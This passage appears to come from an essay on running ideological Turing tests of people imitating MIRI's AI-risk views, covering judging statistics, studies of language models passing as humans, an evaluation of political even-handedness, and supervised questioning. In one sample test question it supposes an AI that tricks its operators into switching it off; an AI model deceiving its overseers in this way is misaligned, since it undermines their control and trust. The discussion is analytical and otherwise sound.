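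A result of "not detected" is weak evidence of a pass because panels of this size usually fail to detect anyone. A perfect pretender, whom judges can only guess about, goes undetected 98 per cent of the time, and the pretender in the example goes undetected 80 per cent of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, this result raises the probability that the player is a perfect pretender from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent.

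People often overstate such results when retelling them. *faking versus making*, a newsletter post, says that all but one of the judges identified Collins as the physicist, although seven of the nine were undecided. Organisers could avoid some of this confusion by making every judge choose and give a percentage confidence. That would also use the faint suspicions of judges who would otherwise answer "don't know". Organisers should also publish every judgement, with the names removed.

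With 37 independent judgements, 24 must be right for the test to detect a pretender, which corresponds to an identification ratio of about 0.30. Judges who are only guessing will get at least 24 right about 5 per cent of the time. If each judgement has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the test will detect the pretender 81 per cent of the time. The larger number of judgements also lets the organisers require more for a pass than a failure to detect. For example, a player might pass only if the judges' score would be very unlikely for somebody they identify 70 per cent of the time.

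| Right choices out of 37 | Verdict | How often this happens if judges can only guess | How often this happens if judges are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 or more | Detected | 5% | 81% |
| 21 to 23 | Undecided | 21% | 16% |
| 20 or fewer | Passed | 74% | 3% |

Someone who initially thought the two kinds of pretender were equally likely should now be about 96 per cent sure that a player who passed was the better kind. The test still can't classify every pretender, since one whom judges catch 60 per cent of the time has roughly a one in three chance of each verdict. The organisers would need many more judgements to distinguish that pretender from a perfect one.

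The 37 judgements have to be independent, and it would be hard to find 37 qualified judges in MIRI's camp who don't recognise the writers. Judges can each make several choices, but one judge's choices tend to resemble each other. If each judge makes six choices and the correlation between any two of them is 0.2, the number of judgements has to double:

1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2

Thirteen judges could make the 78 choices this requires, but they would all read the same six pairs of writers, so a careless answer by one real member would mislead all thirteen. Organisers should therefore report each pair separately and not generalise from six laboratory researchers to all of them.

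### Language models as test-takers

These calculations assume that a person wrote the answers. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) shows that this isn't a safe assumption when players type their answers at home. Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. When the experimenters told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instruction, 56 per cent of the time, which was consistent with guessing. They chose the baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4o, 21 per cent of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

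Kabbach argued that language models were unlikely to pass the Turing test, because their makers want them to be correct and exceptional, while ordinary people make mistakes. He thought developers could train a model to make the right mistakes, but that this would be a scientific challenge. A model may not need to make such mistakes in a five-minute chat, since an instruction to adopt a persona was enough for GPT-4.5 to pass.

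In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says Claude, its AI model, should be able to pass the ideological Turing test by describing each side's views in ways that side "would recognize and support". The evaluation it published instead tested whether models respond even-handedly to opposing requests. Six models received 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, mostly American, with each pair approaching a topic from opposite sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two replies were equally thorough and helpful. The two versions of Claude tested scored 94 and 95 per cent for even-handedness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97, and Meta's Llama 4 was lowest at 66.

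A model that explained both sides equally badly could do well on this measure. No Republican or Democrat said whether he recognised his own view. Anthropic reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, used as a second grader, agreed with Claude on 92 per cent of the pairs it checked, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. But graders can agree on whether two essays are equally thorough without knowing whether a conservative would endorse either. Anthropic could have asked people on each side to rate the replies, as Brand and colleagues did with their writers' reasons. So the evaluation gives some evidence that models can argue either side when asked, but little that they can pass as believers.

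Models should be able to imitate MIRI's camp more easily than most closed groups, because its members have published so much of their argument, including the unedited Discord logs. But Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that models learn from written text, whereas scientists form new knowledge mostly by talking within closed groups. They grant that statistical analysis of published writing can imitate settled knowledge, and expect the difference to show at the frontier, where little has been written down. They describe a 2014 study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a professor's paper attacking the standard detector design. One physicist called it professionally done, with clear figures. But the physicists recognised it as fringe science and ignored it, because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the same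 few people kept citing each other, and it looked like a typical cranky attack on relativity.

A computer could look up some of these reasons. Collins and Thorne reply that somebody could index how often authors cite themselves, for example, but it would be hard to know where to draw the line. They also discuss a "dumb" variant of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant decides whether to switch doors. ChatGPT got it wrong in 2023, and about a year later language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne credit people who had meanwhile written about the variant or corrected the models by hand, not better reasoning. They invented a new variant, found that models and people answered it very differently, and predicted that the models would soon catch up in the same way. If every later success counts as borrowing, no success could prove them wrong. Their explanation also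 doesn't fit the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad very well, because the problems are new each year.

Their account of a different failure, which they call overshadowing, is more useful for writing questions. When an answer is very common in the written record, a model can still give it after somebody has changed the question enough to make the answer absurd. Ngo did something similar when he answered Yudkowsky's question about planners with a stock argument. Judges could therefore ask questions that sound like a famous one but need a different answer. For example, a judge might ask whether an AI whose only goal is to be switched off would resist its operators. Somebody reciting MIRI's arguments will say that it would, to protect its goal. Somebody who has understood the arguments will see that it has no reason to resist being switched off, but good reason to trick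 its operators into doing it sooner. Such questions will stop working once people have written about them, so organisers need new ones each time.

### What supervised questioning restores

If a player types his answers at home and passes, he has shown that he and his tools can produce text that the camp accepts as its own. Organisers can measure how much of this is due to the tools by entering a language model with access to the camp's public writing as an extra player. On any question where the model does as well as the human pretenders, a human's pass is poor evidence that he understands the view. Such a result would also mean that nobody needs a rare intuition to answer that question convincingly, unless the model has acquired the intuition too.

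The organisers have to watch the participant to make sure he answers without outside help. He could sit in a room without a phone or a second screen and type to the judge for the hour that Caplan proposed. The judge would not see or hear him, and would ask follow-up questions, so a memorised essay would not help for long.

Live questioning also makes people worse at arguing. Shapira estimated that his arguments against Hanson were about 60 per cent as good as those he could have made with unlimited time, and he needed five hours with the recording to find better ones. The comparison would still be fair because real members would work under the same pressure, but a player capable of a good imitation might fail because he thinks slowly. Organisers can't reasonably supervise a player for the week he spends on a new idea, so they could allow any tools for that question and then have the judge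 examine each player on his idea, as universities examine doctoral students on their theses. A player who had copied his repair for a proposal from a language model would struggle to say what happens when the judge changes one of its assumptions.

Supervision doesn't stop a player from practising with a language model beforehand. Gonçalves notes that Turing thought it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it built up a structure its makers had planned, and organisers might feel the same about a player who has been drilled for months. But a player who can answer new questions for an hour without help has learned something, however he was taught. Collins and Thorne's argument implies that he would still lack whatever members of the camp tell one another only in conversation. Organisers could test that by adding a third group of pretenders, who had practised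 only with language models, to those who had read MIRI's work and those who had talked with its researchers. If the third group did as well as people who had spent years talking with the researchers, conversation would matter less than Collins thinks, at least in a field where people argue so much in public.
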